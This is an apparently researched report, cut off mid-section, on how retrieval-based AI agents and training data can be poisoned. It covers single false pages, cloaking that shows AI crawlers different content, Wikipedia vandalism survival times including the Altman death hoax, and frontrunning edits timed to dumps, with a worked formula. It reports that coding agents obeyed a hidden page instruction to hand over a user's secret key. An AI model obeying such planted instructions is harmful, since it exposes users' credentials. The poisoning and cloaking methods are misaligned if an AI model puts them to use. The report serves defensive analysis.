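In retrieval, one page may be enough to mislead a model. The model reads that page alongside a handful of others while writing the answer, and doesn't need to have learned anything from it beforehand. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) measured the effect of a single false article by building four small imitation internets with 15,476 articles on 77 sites. A model invented the people, companies and events so that the agents under test could not answer from memory. Each agent could search and read without limit. In half of the runs, the first search returned a false article as the top result,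 written for that question and full of made-up statistics and studies. The true articles were still available, and several agreed with one another.

GPT-5 answered 65.1% of the questions correctly without the false article and 18.2% with it. The older models o3, o1 and GPT-4o lost between 23 and 32 percentage points. GPT-5 hardly searched more with the false article, averaging 6.61 tool calls per question instead of 6.45, and the models remained confident in their wrong answers. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions could be answered by comparing sources.

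The result is strong for these conditions, but the conditions were harsh. The agents knew nothing about the invented subjects, so they had no reason to find a false claim surprising. Shah and Ozgur also used a plain prompt without the safeguards a company might add, and newer models have since replaced all six that they tested. Chen and colleagues, whose test used real search results, found a much smaller effect when the fabrications imitated a single institution. The effect seems to depend heavily on the model and on how much it already knows about the subject. It may know little about an obscure medical or legal question, which is the kind people are most likely to want an agent to look up.

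Neither experiment tested a false page on a site that the agent had been told to trust. An allowlist could make such a page more persuasive because it removes the unlisted sites that might have contradicted the page. If one site on a five-site list serves false text, at most four others can contradict it. An instruction to believe the listed sites also gives the model less reason to check one against another. Both effects seem likely, but measuring them would require planting the same false page in an agent's results with and without an allowlist.

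Targeting retrieval also has two disadvantages for the attacker. The page influences an answer only if somebody asks a relevant question and the search service selects that page, whereas poisoned training data has already changed the model, whatever the user asks. The effect is also easier to undo, because a false page stops working once someone corrects or removes it and the stored copies expire. When Souly and colleagues kept training their poisoned models on clean text, the planted behaviour faded only slowly.

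### One address, two pages at the same moment

In the cases so far, the page changed between the vetting and the fetch, which frequent reviews could in principle catch. They wouldn't catch cloaking, in which a site sends one page to people and a different one to AI systems at the same time. A person could review such a site every day and approve it each time, because the server would always send them the clean page.

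Cloaking also undermines the source links Google displays so that users can check Gemini's answers. A user who clicks a link to a cloaked page sees harmless text that doesn't match the answer, and might reasonably conclude that Gemini made the claim up.

Site owners sometimes have honest reasons to send different pages to people and programs. *Scraping the Web?*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a tool that Cloudflare offers to site owners who don't want AI companies to copy their pages. The tool hides links in a site's code where human visitors can't see them, and unauthorised crawlers that follow the links reach layers of irrelevant decoy pages. Cloudflare carries the traffic of nearly 20% of websites, and a retrieval agent that ignored a site's rules could reach such decoys too. A difference between the two versions of a page therefore proves little about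 the owner's intentions.

### Tests on chatbots and agents

*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful evidence that AI systems repeat text that human visitors never saw, although its purpose was to find out which crawlers supply which chatbots. The researchers set up 20 websites about fictitious people and companies, each with ten details that changed from visitor to visitor. One crawler might read that Alice came from New York and liked ice cream, and another that she came from Los Angeles and liked pie. Returning visitors got the same details as before. The researchers told visitors apart by their network and the browser or crawler name they gave, and the average site had 592 distinct visitors.

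After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about each site. If a chatbot repeated details that only one visitor had received, its information must have come through that visitor. The researchers ignored single matches, since a chatbot could guess one word by chance. They found a source for 18 of the chatbots, and the other four returned nothing about the sites.

These 18 chatbots therefore repeated deliberately false details from a version of a page that the server had generated for one crawler. This is split-view poisoning, though the researchers had no malicious intent. They also made it easy, because nobody else had written about the fictitious people, so nothing contradicted the sites, and the prompts asked each chatbot to pass on whatever the subjects said about themselves, even if it appeared nowhere else.

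The security company SPLX ran a more pointed test in October 2025, soon after OpenAI released Atlas, a browser that lets ChatGPT open and read pages. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a website for a made-up designer from Oregon. Human visitors saw an ordinary portfolio, but requests identified as coming from AI tools received a profile calling her a "Notorious Product Saboteur" with a record of failed projects and ethical violations. Atlas and the other AI tools in the test repeated the false profile, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity flagged a problem.

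SPLX also put five fictional résumés online and asked Atlas to score them for a job. One candidate's page showed AI visitors grander titles and more leadership experience than it showed humans, and she came first with 88 points out of 100. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that human visitors saw, she came last with 26, and the other four scores did not change.

The 62-point difference came from the inflated résumé, not from the cloaking. An applicant who sent everyone the inflated version would presumably have scored 88 too. Cloaking only kept a recruiter who opened the page from noticing the exaggeration. SPLX reported one ranking for each version and sells protection against such attacks, so its numbers are best read as an illustration. Its engineer Ivan Vlahov told CyberScoop, a security news site, that the team had built a site that could show different content to different visitors.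 This took no special access, because the server relied on the name that each visitor's software gave.

Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, ran a related test with a more serious aim for the software company JFrog. A small internal site showed human visitors ordinary programming documentation but asked AI agents to prove their identity by handing over a secret key stored on the user's computer. The coding assistant Cursor complied when running each of three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, and newer models may be less likely to comply. Hidden instructions like this one also rarely worked in Chen and colleagues' tests. For a reader of medical or legal pages, plausible false evidence is a greater concern than hidden instructions.

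### How reliably can a site recognise an agent?

All of this depends on the server detecting that its visitor is an AI system. Some AI systems identify themselves, as OpenAI's crawlers do. Others can be detected by traces of the software that operates the browser, or because they connect from a data centre instead of a home. *FP-Agent* (2026) examines how seven commercial and open-source browsing agents differ in their browser details and in how they behave on a page, so that website operators can recognise them and decide what to allow. The same information would help an operator who wanted to mislead the agents.

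Zychlinski suggests that agents vary their identifying details and blend in with human visitors, so that a cloaking site can't reliably detect them. Some systems already do something like this, though perhaps for other reasons. Seiden and colleagues found that six of the 18 chatbots got at least some of their text through requests that looked like they came from ordinary browsers, and Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, appeared to rotate through a long list of browser names. A disguised agent is more likely to receive the page that people see, but the disguise also gets around site owners' legitimate decisions to keep AI systems out.

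Many chatbots don't visit the site when they answer. Seiden and colleagues found text from the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave in 10 of the 18 systems. Claude's came through Brave's crawler and Copilot's through Bing's, while Perplexity used Google's as well as its own, which the company had not made public. In the attack that Zychlinski describes, the server sends the harmless page to Google's crawler to avoid detection. A chatbot that relies on Google's copies would receive the harmless page too.

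To mislead that chatbot, someone would have to give Google the false version, and search companies have spent years looking for sites that do this. Agents that read from a large search index may therefore have some protection against cloaking that agents with their own crawlers lack. But this only works if the search company notices, and the sites that Seiden and colleagues built sent different text to every crawler and still reached the chatbots.

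The researchers owned the websites in all of these tests, and an allowlist would have excluded them because they had no reputation to exploit. A trusted site would become dangerous in this way only if its owner turned dishonest, hackers took over the server, or a new owner acquired the domain. In the last two cases, cloaking would help the attacker by hiding the change from the site's former readers and the person who maintains the allowlist. Zychlinski proposed large-scale crawling to find out how widespread agent-targeted cloaking already was, but none of these studies attempted it.

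### When the live page is not live

Seiden and colleagues also tested how long chatbots keep text after it has left the web. They took ten of their sites offline and, on the other ten, used the standard robots.txt file to ask all crawlers to stay away. A week later, seven of the eight chatbots whose text had come through search crawlers still repeated it from the offline sites. ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity still did so after two weeks. Of the 18 chatbots, 12 kept repeating text from both groups of sites, and only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped for both.

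While the sites were online, answers from Baidu's ERNIE contained only text that had been served to an ordinary-looking browser. After the sites went offline, its answers also repeated text that had been served to Baidu's search crawler. ERNIE may fetch the live page when it can and use a stored copy when it can't, or the researchers may have missed the crawler's text the first time. If ERNIE does use stored copies, the version of a page behind its answer could depend on whether the site's server was working that day.

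A user usually can't tell which of these happened. Stored copies can keep out a new owner's text for a while, but they can also hide the fact that a domain has lapsed, because a chatbot might keep quoting the old site during the five weeks or more that a deleted .com name is offline. The researchers followed the offline sites for only two weeks, so they don't know whether the copies would have lasted that long.

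The copies also delay repairs. If a hospital deletes a page that hackers planted on its site, chatbots may still be repeating it two weeks later. Replacing the page with a correct one might work faster, because the next crawler to visit would collect the new text. Seiden and colleagues removed pages and blocked crawlers but did not publish corrections, so their experiment doesn't show how quickly a chatbot would start using a corrected page.

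## How long do false edits on Wikipedia survive, and how soon do AI systems repeat them?

A developer who puts Wikipedia on an allowlist accepts text that almost anyone can change at any time. Wikipedia is also one of the easiest places to measure how long false text lasts, because it keeps the old versions of each article and the time of every change. Search engines and chatbots publish no such record, so evidence of when they started or stopped repeating a false sentence usually comes from screenshots.

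### How Wikipedia catches bad edits

Most edits to Wikipedia appear immediately, and volunteers check them afterwards. They look through a running list of recent changes, and many also watch particular articles for edits. When volunteers find a bad edit, they restore the previous version, which takes a click or two. This is called a reversion, and an edit's survival time is how long it stays in place before it is reverted.

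According to *The correction runs on a different clock* (onyxdigital, 2026), a program called ClueBot NG examines every edit and often reverts vandalism within seconds, although the figures for how much it catches come from the bot's own statistics page. If an article attracts repeated trouble, administrators can restrict who edits it. Semi-protection blocks edits from accounts that are less than four days old or have made fewer than ten edits. A milder setting, called pending changes, lets newcomers edit, but most readers don't see the result until an experienced editor accepts it. Under the strictest rule, editors should remove any unsourced contentious claim about a living person immediately, without waiting for a discussion.

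These defences work best on edits that look bad. A program can recognise an insult or an emptied page. A volunteer checking hundreds of changes can spot an unlikely claim, but rarely has time to open the book that a footnote cites. Administrators mostly protect a page after the trouble has started. These defences therefore do little to stop a neutrally worded false sentence with a footnote in an article that nobody follows.

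### Five minutes or two and a half hours

Carlini and colleagues measured how long false edits survive as part of their work on frontrunning poisoning, in which an attacker alters a page just before the predictable moment when somebody will copy it. They used the public record of all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. Planting false edits and timing their removal would have been the most accurate method, but they considered it unethical.

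The record has no label for vandalism, but editors usually attach a short comment to a change, and comments on reversions, including those by automated tools, tend to contain a stock word such as "revert" or the abbreviation "rv". The researchers compiled a list of these words from a sample of comments and counted every edit whose comment contained one as a reversion. They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, and took the time between the two as the survival time.

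| Time since the bad edit | Share of reversions that editors had made by then |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 65% |
| 1 hour | about 68% |
| 1 day | about 90% |

The median is therefore about five minutes, but the paper gives an average of 2.5 hours, 30 times as long. A few very slow reversions can cause a gap this large. If editors undo nine edits after five minutes each and a tenth after ten days, the median is five minutes and the average is just over 24 hours.

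The table also shows that reversions slow sharply. Half came in the first five minutes, but only about 3% came between half an hour and an hour. Among edits that were eventually reverted, one that had lasted 30 minutes had about a 90% chance of lasting another 30. This is probably because programs and patrolling volunteers check edits while they are new. Once an edit drops down the list of recent changes, it stays until a reader happens to recognize the error. Carlini and colleagues did not test that explanation.

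The researchers' average is probably too low. If a tenth of the reversions took more than a day, those alone add at least 2.4 hours to the average, and those that took between an hour and a day add at least another 13 minutes. The average should therefore be more than 2.5 hours. Rounding may explain part of the discrepancy, or the researchers may have left out the slowest cases.

For a retrieval agent, the average time a false edit survives matters more than the median. Suppose an article receives one false edit a month, and each lasts 2.5 hours. The article is then wrong for 30 hours a year, and an agent that opens it at a random moment has about a 1 in 290 chance of reading the false version. If every edit lasted five minutes, the chance would be less than 1 in 8,000. Edits reverted within the first hour contribute at most nine minutes to the average, and the third that take longest to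 revert account for the rest. When an agent does read a false edit, it is therefore most likely one that lasts for hours or days.

### What the figures leave out

The measurement covers only edits that somebody reverted, so it misses false sentences that nobody noticed and those that an editor rewrote without using a word on the list. The method also shortens some of the times it records. Suppose a vandal changed an article on Monday, somebody else fixed a comma on Thursday, and a volunteer then restored the old version. The researchers measured from Thursday. They also caught mainly reversions by automated tools, which work quickly. For these reasons they regard their figures as lower bounds, and they note that none of them is an active Wikipedia contributor.

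The table may also overstate how long crude vandalism lasts, because editors revert clumsy wording too, and they revert each other in disputes about what an article should include. These disputes can go on for days over text that isn't false. In August 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation said that volunteers deal with most vandalism within ten minutes. That is consistent with the table, where more than half of the reversions happened within that time, but "most" could mean 55% or 95%.

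The figures are also an average over millions of articles, and Carlini and colleagues warn that review takes longer on less active articles and in languages with fewer moderators. A popular biography in English should be among the safest pages. The data end in June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT made it much easier to write large amounts of plausible false text, so the pattern may have changed.

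### The day Google reported Sam Altman's death

On Wednesday 12 August 2026, Google told people who searched for Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that he had died that day. The statement appeared in his knowledge panel, the box of facts that Google places at the top of its results. Google's software fills these boxes automatically from the Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things that draws on many public sources. tbreak's *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died* gives the times of the main edits from Wikipedia's revision history, and the rest of the day can be reconstructed around them:

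| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:47 | An editor rewrites Altman's biography to say that he was assassinated in Seattle that day, and puts the page into the past tense |
| 10:29 | A volunteer reverts the edit |
| 12:36 | Somebody posts a screenshot of Google's panel with a date of death |
| 12:39 | A second account puts the date of death back, and editors remove it within minutes |
| Later | Vandals call Altman a "dropout" and change his surname; the page goes under semi-protection |
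| By 20:19 | Google says that the date no longer appears |

The first edit lasted 42 minutes, according to *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life* (Kolbe, Bri and colleagues, 2026), an item in The Signpost, the newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write. Other accounts say 41, presumably because they counted the seconds. Either figure puts the edit among the 35% of edits that lasted longest in Carlini and colleagues' data, even though the page was the biography of one of the best-known people in technology. Wikipedia's software had flagged the change as a possible unsourced addition to the biography of a living person, as onyxdigital notes, but the false text stayed until a volunteer acted.

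The attention then drew more vandals, and Kolbe and colleagues report that several temporary accounts, which Wikipedia gives to people who edit without registering, briefly put the claim back. According to Dagens PS's *Google dödförklarade Sam Altman*, the page received 22 edits that day, compared with five earlier in August. The Wikimedia Foundation said that volunteers had reverted the false versions after one to 43 minutes.

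The screenshot of Google's panel went up three minutes before the second account restored the false date, so the panel must have picked up the date earlier, most likely from the first edit. If so, Google's software copied it during the 42 minutes it was on the page. The panel probably kept showing the date for about two hours after Wikipedia corrected it, although the person who posted the screenshot may have taken it a while before.

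Nobody outside Google knows when the panel stopped showing the false date. Google's post on X said that the date was "no longer appearing" and "was not a manual change by Google". McNeal (2026) quoted the post in *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*, which went online at 20:19 UTC, so the date had disappeared by then. It was on Google for between a few minutes and about ten and a half hours.

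Google blamed people who vandalise public sources of information and did not name Wikipedia. Complex's *No, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Isn't Dead* points out that the panels draw on hundreds of sources, so the date could have come through another site or database. But the panel gave the same false date as the Wikipedia edit within hours of it, so an independent error is hard to believe.

The panel should have been easy to catch because it still described Altman as the current chief executive of OpenAI, next to a date of death. IBTimes UK's *Google Search Result Falsely Declares Sam Altman Dead* (2026) reports that Google combines its sources and runs automated checks for inaccuracies. Those checks did not stop the contradiction from appearing.

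### Does the case say anything about AI systems?

According to tbreak, the date in Google's panel came from the older, structured part of Google Search, not from an AI Overview, the answer that a language model writes above the results. Some accounts still treat the episode as an AI failure. OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO*, an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes the panel as an AI system in a summary that is itself AI-generated. onyxdigital found no sign that any language model had repeated the claim after Wikipedia removed it.

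The case shows that a large automated system can copy a change on Wikipedia in less than 42 minutes and display it to the public the same day, but it is weak evidence about whether a retrieval agent would have believed the article. An agent that opened it at ten o'clock that morning would have found a whole biography in the past tense, on a site that its developer had told it to trust. Its training would have indicated that Altman was alive, but it is sensible to trust a recent page over older information about whether someone has died. A careful agent would have looked for a second report and found none.

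AI answers have repeated a death hoax from sources other than Wikipedia. On 25 June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist displayed the claim that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies, according to the AI Incident Database's *Search engines* page. The answer cited a fabricated article from a supposed local news station, alongside a real but unrelated ABC News report. The database links the episode to a Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI systems. DuckDuckGo said that somebody had "deliberately tricked" the tool, and fixed the result. An allowlist of established publishers would have excluded the invented station and the Reddit posts, but if it included Wikipedia, it would not have blocked the Altman edit.

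### The reported second case

Reports at the time said that vandals had done the same thing to the biography of a second AI executive on 13 August, and that Google's panel had again shown a living person as dead. onyxdigital included this case in an early draft based on screenshots and a forum thread, then read every edit to the article over the previous six months. None of them added or removed a claim that the executive had died, or a date of death. The only dispute was over whether to mention a member of the executive's family.

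The claim seems to come from one outlet, the Indian edition of Business Insider, which put both names in a headline. onyxdigital is a self-published blog that gives one person's reading of the edit history, but that history is public, so anyone can repeat the check, and the writer was correcting his own mistake. The Wikimedia Foundation also confirmed vandalism only on Altman's page. Careless dates may have added to the confusion, since NDTV's *Google Search Error Shows Sam Altman As Dead* (2026) dates Altman's case to "Wednesday, August 13", which was a Thursday.

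Google's panel may still have shown a false date for the second executive, but if it did, an edit to that person's Wikipedia article was not the cause.

### The same mistake in 2023 and 2007

Google had made this error before. According to PhoneArena's *Last weekend Google spread the date that Eminem died*, people who looked up the rapper on 10 December 2023 might have seen a panel that showed him as dead. Someone had changed his Wikipedia article as a joke, and the same thing happened to the rapper Bia that weekend. A Google representative told Newsweek that the company's systems for detecting tampering with its sources were "not perfect". Nearly three years later, a similar false edit appeared in the panel for a much more closely watched person.

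People can spread a false claim on Wikipedia as quickly as software can. In 2007, according to onyxdigital, a false report of the comedian Sinbad's death stayed on Wikipedia for about 72 minutes and became international news. Journalists and fans spread it, but they could at least phone someone and print a correction, and readers could see who had made the mistake.

### Hoaxes that last for months

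The Altman edit was the sort that Wikipedia handles well. It concerned a famous person, it was dramatic, and thousands of people knew it was false. In 2005, somebody wrote a fabricated biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler that linked him to the Kennedy assassinations, and it stayed on Wikipedia from May to September. That is roughly four months, about as long as 4,000 edits like the one to Altman's page would last in total.

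Seigenthaler wrote that Answers.com and Reference.com, which republished Wikipedia's articles, kept the false version for three weeks after Wikipedia corrected it. The test in which chatbots repeated text from websites two weeks after the sites went offline suggests that today's AI systems can be about as slow to update, but nobody has timed them on a corrected Wikipedia article.

A false claim that survives on Wikipedia can also gain a citation that appears to support it. A hurried writer repeats the unsourced claim in an article, and an editor then adds that article to Wikipedia as the source. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this process citogenesis in 2011, and Wikipedia keeps a list of confirmed cases. An agent that follows the footnote finds a real publication that agrees with the claim. Cross-checking fails because both texts go back to the same invention, and a person who checks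 the footnote can make the same mistake.

Edits like these make the average survival time a poor guide to the worst cases. A hoax that editors discover after four months is recorded as one slow reversion, or isn't recorded at all if an administrator deletes the article. The average also leaves out hoaxes that editors haven't discovered yet, because their survival time can't be measured.

### Rewriting for clients

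Some people are paid to alter Wikipedia and have an incentive to make their changes last. In February 2026, *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* (Pacifici, 2026) drew attention to an investigation of the same title by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom.

Paid rewriting is harder to detect than a hoax because it can be done without adding a false sentence. An editor can move a scandal from the opening to the end of an article, replace a critical newspaper report with a friendlier one, or add so much about a client's charity work that the rest looks minor. Each change may cite a real source and break no obvious rule. Wikimedia's terms of use require paid editors to disclose who is paying them, but volunteers have to find those who don't disclose it.

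Vandals usually lose interest after a few reversions, but a firm paid to edit an article can keep watching it and argue for its version. Survival times would reveal little about this kind of editing, because if the other editors accept the new wording, nobody reverts it and the article's history shows no dispute. An agent that answers a question about the firm's client will then give a slanted summary with accurate citations, and a user who checks them will find nothing wrong.

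### Errors from AI translation

Well-meaning contributors can leave lasting errors too. The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles into other languages and tells them to use language models for most of the work. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that a job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week. By then the association had published more than 1,500 articles.

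The Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu checked some of the translations. One draft, about the La Bourdonnaye family of French nobles, cited a page of a book for the family's origins, but that page doesn't mention them. Other translations had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences. In an article on the French Senate election of 1879, whole paragraphs cited unrelated material.

Lebleu took the first few translations on a list rather than picking out failures, but a handful of articles is too few to give an error rate. Nobody measured how long the errors had stood. They are likely to last because an invented sentence that cites a book and page number looks better supported than a true sentence with no footnote, and nobody can tell the difference without finding the book. A retrieval agent that favours text with citations would tend to select these errors, and it usually can't open the book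 either.

The editors let the translations continue, but decided that an association translator who receives four justified warnings within six months for text that its sources don't support will lose the right to edit after one more case. Other editors may then delete that person's contributions unless somebody in good standing takes responsibility for them. Jonathan Zimmermann, who founded the association, told 404 Media that errors "absolutely do occur". He said translators must check their work against the sources and must now also run each finished draft through a second language model to look for discrepancies. He called the first results highly effective but gave no figures.

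A second model can compare a translation with the original article, which should expose a swapped source or an added sentence but not an error in the original. If a hoax has been in a French article for months, a faithful translation copies it into a new English article whose edit history starts on the day of the translation.

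## How can an edit be timed to the moment a snapshot is taken?

A false sentence that stays on Wikipedia for five minutes usually reaches only the people and programs that open the article during that time. But if one of those programs is copying the whole encyclopedia, the sentence goes into the copy. A volunteer who reverts the edit a moment later corrects the live article, but the copy that other people download still contains the false sentence.

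Frontrunning poisoning exploits this gap, because a false edit only has to last until somebody copies the page. The name comes from financial trading, where a broker frontruns a client by buying shares just before the client's large order raises the price. Carlini and colleagues present the attack as an extension of split-view poisoning to attackers who can't keep control of a page. A vandal on Wikipedia may have only minutes, while someone who holds a re-registered domain can wait years for a download.

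### Why the copy keeps the edit

Wikipedia publishes dumps partly so that people who want all of its text don't have to crawl the live site. Developers have trained many language models on these dumps. More than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential model that Google released in 2018, came from English Wikipedia, and its makers advised others to download the latest dump.

A dump is a fixed file, so reverting an edit later doesn't change it. Universities host mirrors of the dumps, and volunteers share them by torrent or upload them to the Internet Archive. An engineer on Wikimedia Phabricator, Wikimedia's site for tracking technical work, thanked people for this and said that the more backups and mirrors there were, the better. These copies protect the encyclopedia from loss, but they also make a false sentence in a dump very hard to recall.

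False text in a dump can also end up in databases. DBpedia, for example, extracts facts from Wikipedia's dumps so that people can run precise queries on them. Carlini and colleagues describe an analyst who asks which politicians were gang members. One false edit in the right dump could add a person to that list, and the analyst would see only a name in a table, without the article around it. Such databases may update even less often than the dumps, so the researchers think an error could last several months.

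### How Wikipedia made its copies in 2022

When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, Wikimedia copied English Wikipedia on two fixed dates each month and published live progress reports on each run. Its software sorted the articles by ID, a number each article gets when it is created, and divided them among several programs running in parallel. Each program went through its share in order, and the whole job took nearly a day.

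A dump made this way doesn't show Wikipedia as it stood at any one moment. If one worker reached an article about a river at 8 a.m. and another reached an article about a painter at 8 p.m., the dump would include a noon edit to the painter's article but leave out a noon edit to the river's.

An attacker therefore had to predict when a worker would reach a particular article, not just when the run would begin. This was possible because Wikimedia announced the start of each run, and the workers always copied articles in the same order and at nearly the same speed. So an article copied about five hours into one run would be copied about five hours into the next.

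Wikimedia didn't publish when it copied each article, but the researchers could estimate the time afterwards from public records. The copying must have happened after the last edit that appears in the dump and before the first edit that is missing. If an article is rarely edited, those two edits may be days apart. The same worker copied the articles just before and after it in the queue at nearly the same time, so their edits narrow the range.

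The estimates for past runs were off by at most 27 minutes on average. Most predictions for the next run came within about 30 minutes of the time the researchers later reconstructed for it. Adding the two errors, they concluded that an attacker could predict the true copying time to within an hour, on average.

### The estimate, in words and as a formula

A planted edit can miss the dump in two ways. It can come too late, after the worker has already copied the article, or so early that somebody reverts it before the worker arrives. Carlini and colleagues calculated, for each article, the chance that an edit avoids both, and then averaged over all the articles:

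**poisoned share = (1/N) × Σ (1 − Lᵢ) × (1 − Rᵢ)**

The sum runs over all N articles. Lᵢ is 1 if the edit to article i comes too late and 0 if it comes in time. Rᵢ is the probability that somebody reverts the edit before the worker copies the article, which the researchers took from their data on survival times. They knew each copying time only as a range, so they assumed the worst case for the attacker. They counted an edit as late if it came after the earliest possible copying time, and they calculated the chance of a reversion up to the latest possible one.

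Suppose that somebody edits three invented articles at noon. About 65% of the reversions in the researchers' data came within 30 minutes and about 68% within an hour, which gives these results:

| Invented article | Possible copying time | Late? | Chance that the edit is still there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A village | 12:10 to 12:30 | No | 35% | 0.35 |
| A moth | 12:40 to 13:00 | No | 32% | 0.32 |
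| A footballer | 11:50 to 12:20 | Counted as late | Not needed | 0 |

The poisoned share is (0.35 + 0.32 + 0) / 3, or about 22%. The footballer's article counts as zero even though the worker might have copied it at 12:20 with the false edit in place, so the researchers call their result a lower bound.

Making all three edits earlier would get the footballer's edit in before the snapshot but give volunteers more time to revert the other two. If the edits were made a day earlier, none would be late, but volunteers would have reverted about 90% of them, and the share left in the snapshot would fall to 10%. The researchers tried many different shifts, applying each one to all the edits, and reported the one that gave the highest share, which was 6.5% for English Wikipedia.

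### How much weight the 6.5% can bear

Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents if nothing else prevented it. This would require editing more than six million articles in about a day, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its blocking of misbehaving accounts would probably keep anyone from reaching that figure. The figure is more useful as the chance, about 1 in 15, that one timed edit to an ordinary article ends up in the dump.

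If Wikimedia copied each article twice a month, an edit made at a random time and lasting 2.5 hours, the average in the same study, would have about a 0.7% chance of appearing in the next dump. By this measure, timing the edit made success about nine times as likely.

The researchers planted no edits, so nobody has confirmed that planted edits would behave like the past edits in the data. They also found the best shift in hindsight, while a real attacker would have had to guess it in advance. They don't consider this a serious flaw, because an attacker could make a good guess from records of earlier dumps.

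Other choices make the estimate too low. It assumes one attempt per article, but an attacker could restore the same sentence after each reversion. Repeated edits may lead administrators to protect the page, though, as they did with Sam Altman's biography. A plausible false sentence with a footnote would probably last longer than the formula assumes, so its author would have less need to time it.

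The 6.5% figure also looks low beside the paper's own survival data. The data indicate that about 10% of reverted edits last more than a day, so edits made a day ahead should have succeeded about 10% of the time, as in the invented example. That is more than the best result in the paper, which doesn't explain the difference. The researchers may have tried only a narrow range of shifts, or the possible copying times for some articles may have been much wider than the average suggests. The 6.5% figure is a rough estimate from one period in 2022, and the true chance could well have been higher.

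That doubt also affects how much of the danger came from predictable snapshot times. If an edit made a day early works about as well as a carefully timed one, hiding the minute at which each article is copied would help less than the paper implies.

### Smaller Wikipedias

Carlini and colleagues repeated the calculation for 35 other languages in Wiki-40B, a collection of Wikipedia text that developers often use to train multilingual models. In 22 of the 35, the attack was more likely to succeed than in English. The results ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

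The researchers attribute this mainly to how predictable the copying is. A small Wikipedia takes less time to copy, so there is less room for error in predicting when a worker will reach an article. It also changes less between dumps, which keeps the copying speed steady. Some larger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, had results close to those of the English edition.

The low figures for the Slovak and Slovenian Wikipedias don't mean that those editions are safe. People edit them less often, so the study had fewer edits to use in estimating when pages were copied. The possible times therefore covered wide ranges, and the pessimistic method counted many edits as failures. The study also left out German, Chinese and Czech because the researchers couldn't get the dumps they needed.

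Developers also depend more on Wikipedia for languages other than English, because there is less good text elsewhere. Multilingual BERT was trained entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages. A training set would therefore contain fewer sources competing with a false sentence in a small edition, and an agent searching in that language would probably find fewer too.

### What Wikimedia has changed

Wikimedia has rebuilt much of this system since 2022. In July 2025 it moved the old dumps to new scheduling software, which had some early faults. It has also developed a second set of copies, known as Dumps 2 among its staff and as MediaWiki Content File Exports on its download page.

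The new exports read from large internal tables that already hold the text, instead of sending workers through the live encyclopedia. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) describes a table with the current version of every page on every Wikimedia wiki, updated once a day. A related table holds all past versions. A separate job finds and fixes versions that the tables have missed or recorded wrongly. It corrects copying errors, so it would not catch a false sentence that was copied accurately.

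In January 2026 the Foundation decided to publish these files and to make both old and new dumps monthly. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a volunteer whose programs depended on the mid-month dump complained that it had not appeared, and an engineer agreed that Wikimedia should have announced the change first.

With half as many dumps, an attacker has half as many moments to aim at, but anyone who relies on the dumps now waits longer for a corrected version. The effect of the new design is harder to judge, because the engineers' notes don't give enough detail and the 2022 figures don't describe the new files. If an export takes all its articles from the same daily update, they share roughly the same cut-off, and an article's place in the queue no longer matters. An attacker would then have to predict one time for the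 whole encyclopedia, which could be easier or harder depending on how regular the update is.

The old process hasn't disappeared either. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page labels the old text dumps as deprecated, meaning that people should move to the new ones. But an engineer said on Wikimedia Phabricator that this applies only to two kinds of file, and that Wikimedia has no plan to drop the kind with the current text of articles, which many volunteers' programs use. The explanation doesn't cover whether the old software still goes through the articles in order of ID.

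Wikimedia said it made the change for reliability and simpler code. Carlini and colleagues had recommended a randomised order and a hold period to Wikimedia, whose researchers had acknowledged the problem. But the engineers' plan for the new exports, *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2025), doesn't mention frontrunning or either remedy. In a test run, writing the full history of English Wikipedia took just over 26 hours. This delays release, but the plan doesn't use the time to remove bad edits.

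Which file someone downloads makes some difference. A file with the full history contains the false edit, and also its reversion if a volunteer made one before the cut-off. A file with only current versions contains whatever text was on the page at the cut-off, and doesn't show a reversion made even a minute later.

### The commercial feeds

Wikimedia Enterprise also sells access to Wikimedia content to companies that reuse it on a large scale. According to its *Snapshot API* documentation, a full copy of a Wikipedia edition is available once a month for free, and weekly or daily to paying customers. Updates start on a fixed schedule, and the service advises customers to wait a few hours before downloading so that the files are complete. The documentation doesn't describe any review of the text during that wait.

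The same documentation warns that a copy may contain a small number of articles that Wikipedia has already deleted, and tells customers to remove them by downloading the next copy. A customer could therefore still receive a hoax that administrators have removed. Each article comes with information that may help customers spot problems, including an estimate of how likely editors are to revert its latest edit, but customers must decide how to use that information.

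Wikimedia Enterprise's *Getting Started* guide describes two other ways to get the text. One returns the current version of a single article on request. The other, for paying customers only, sends every change as it happens or collects the changes into hourly files. A customer who receives every change also receives every act of vandalism, but the reversion arrives through the same feed, usually soon afterwards.

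### Which systems read which copy

The danger of a timed edit depends on how a retrieval agent gets its Wikipedia text:

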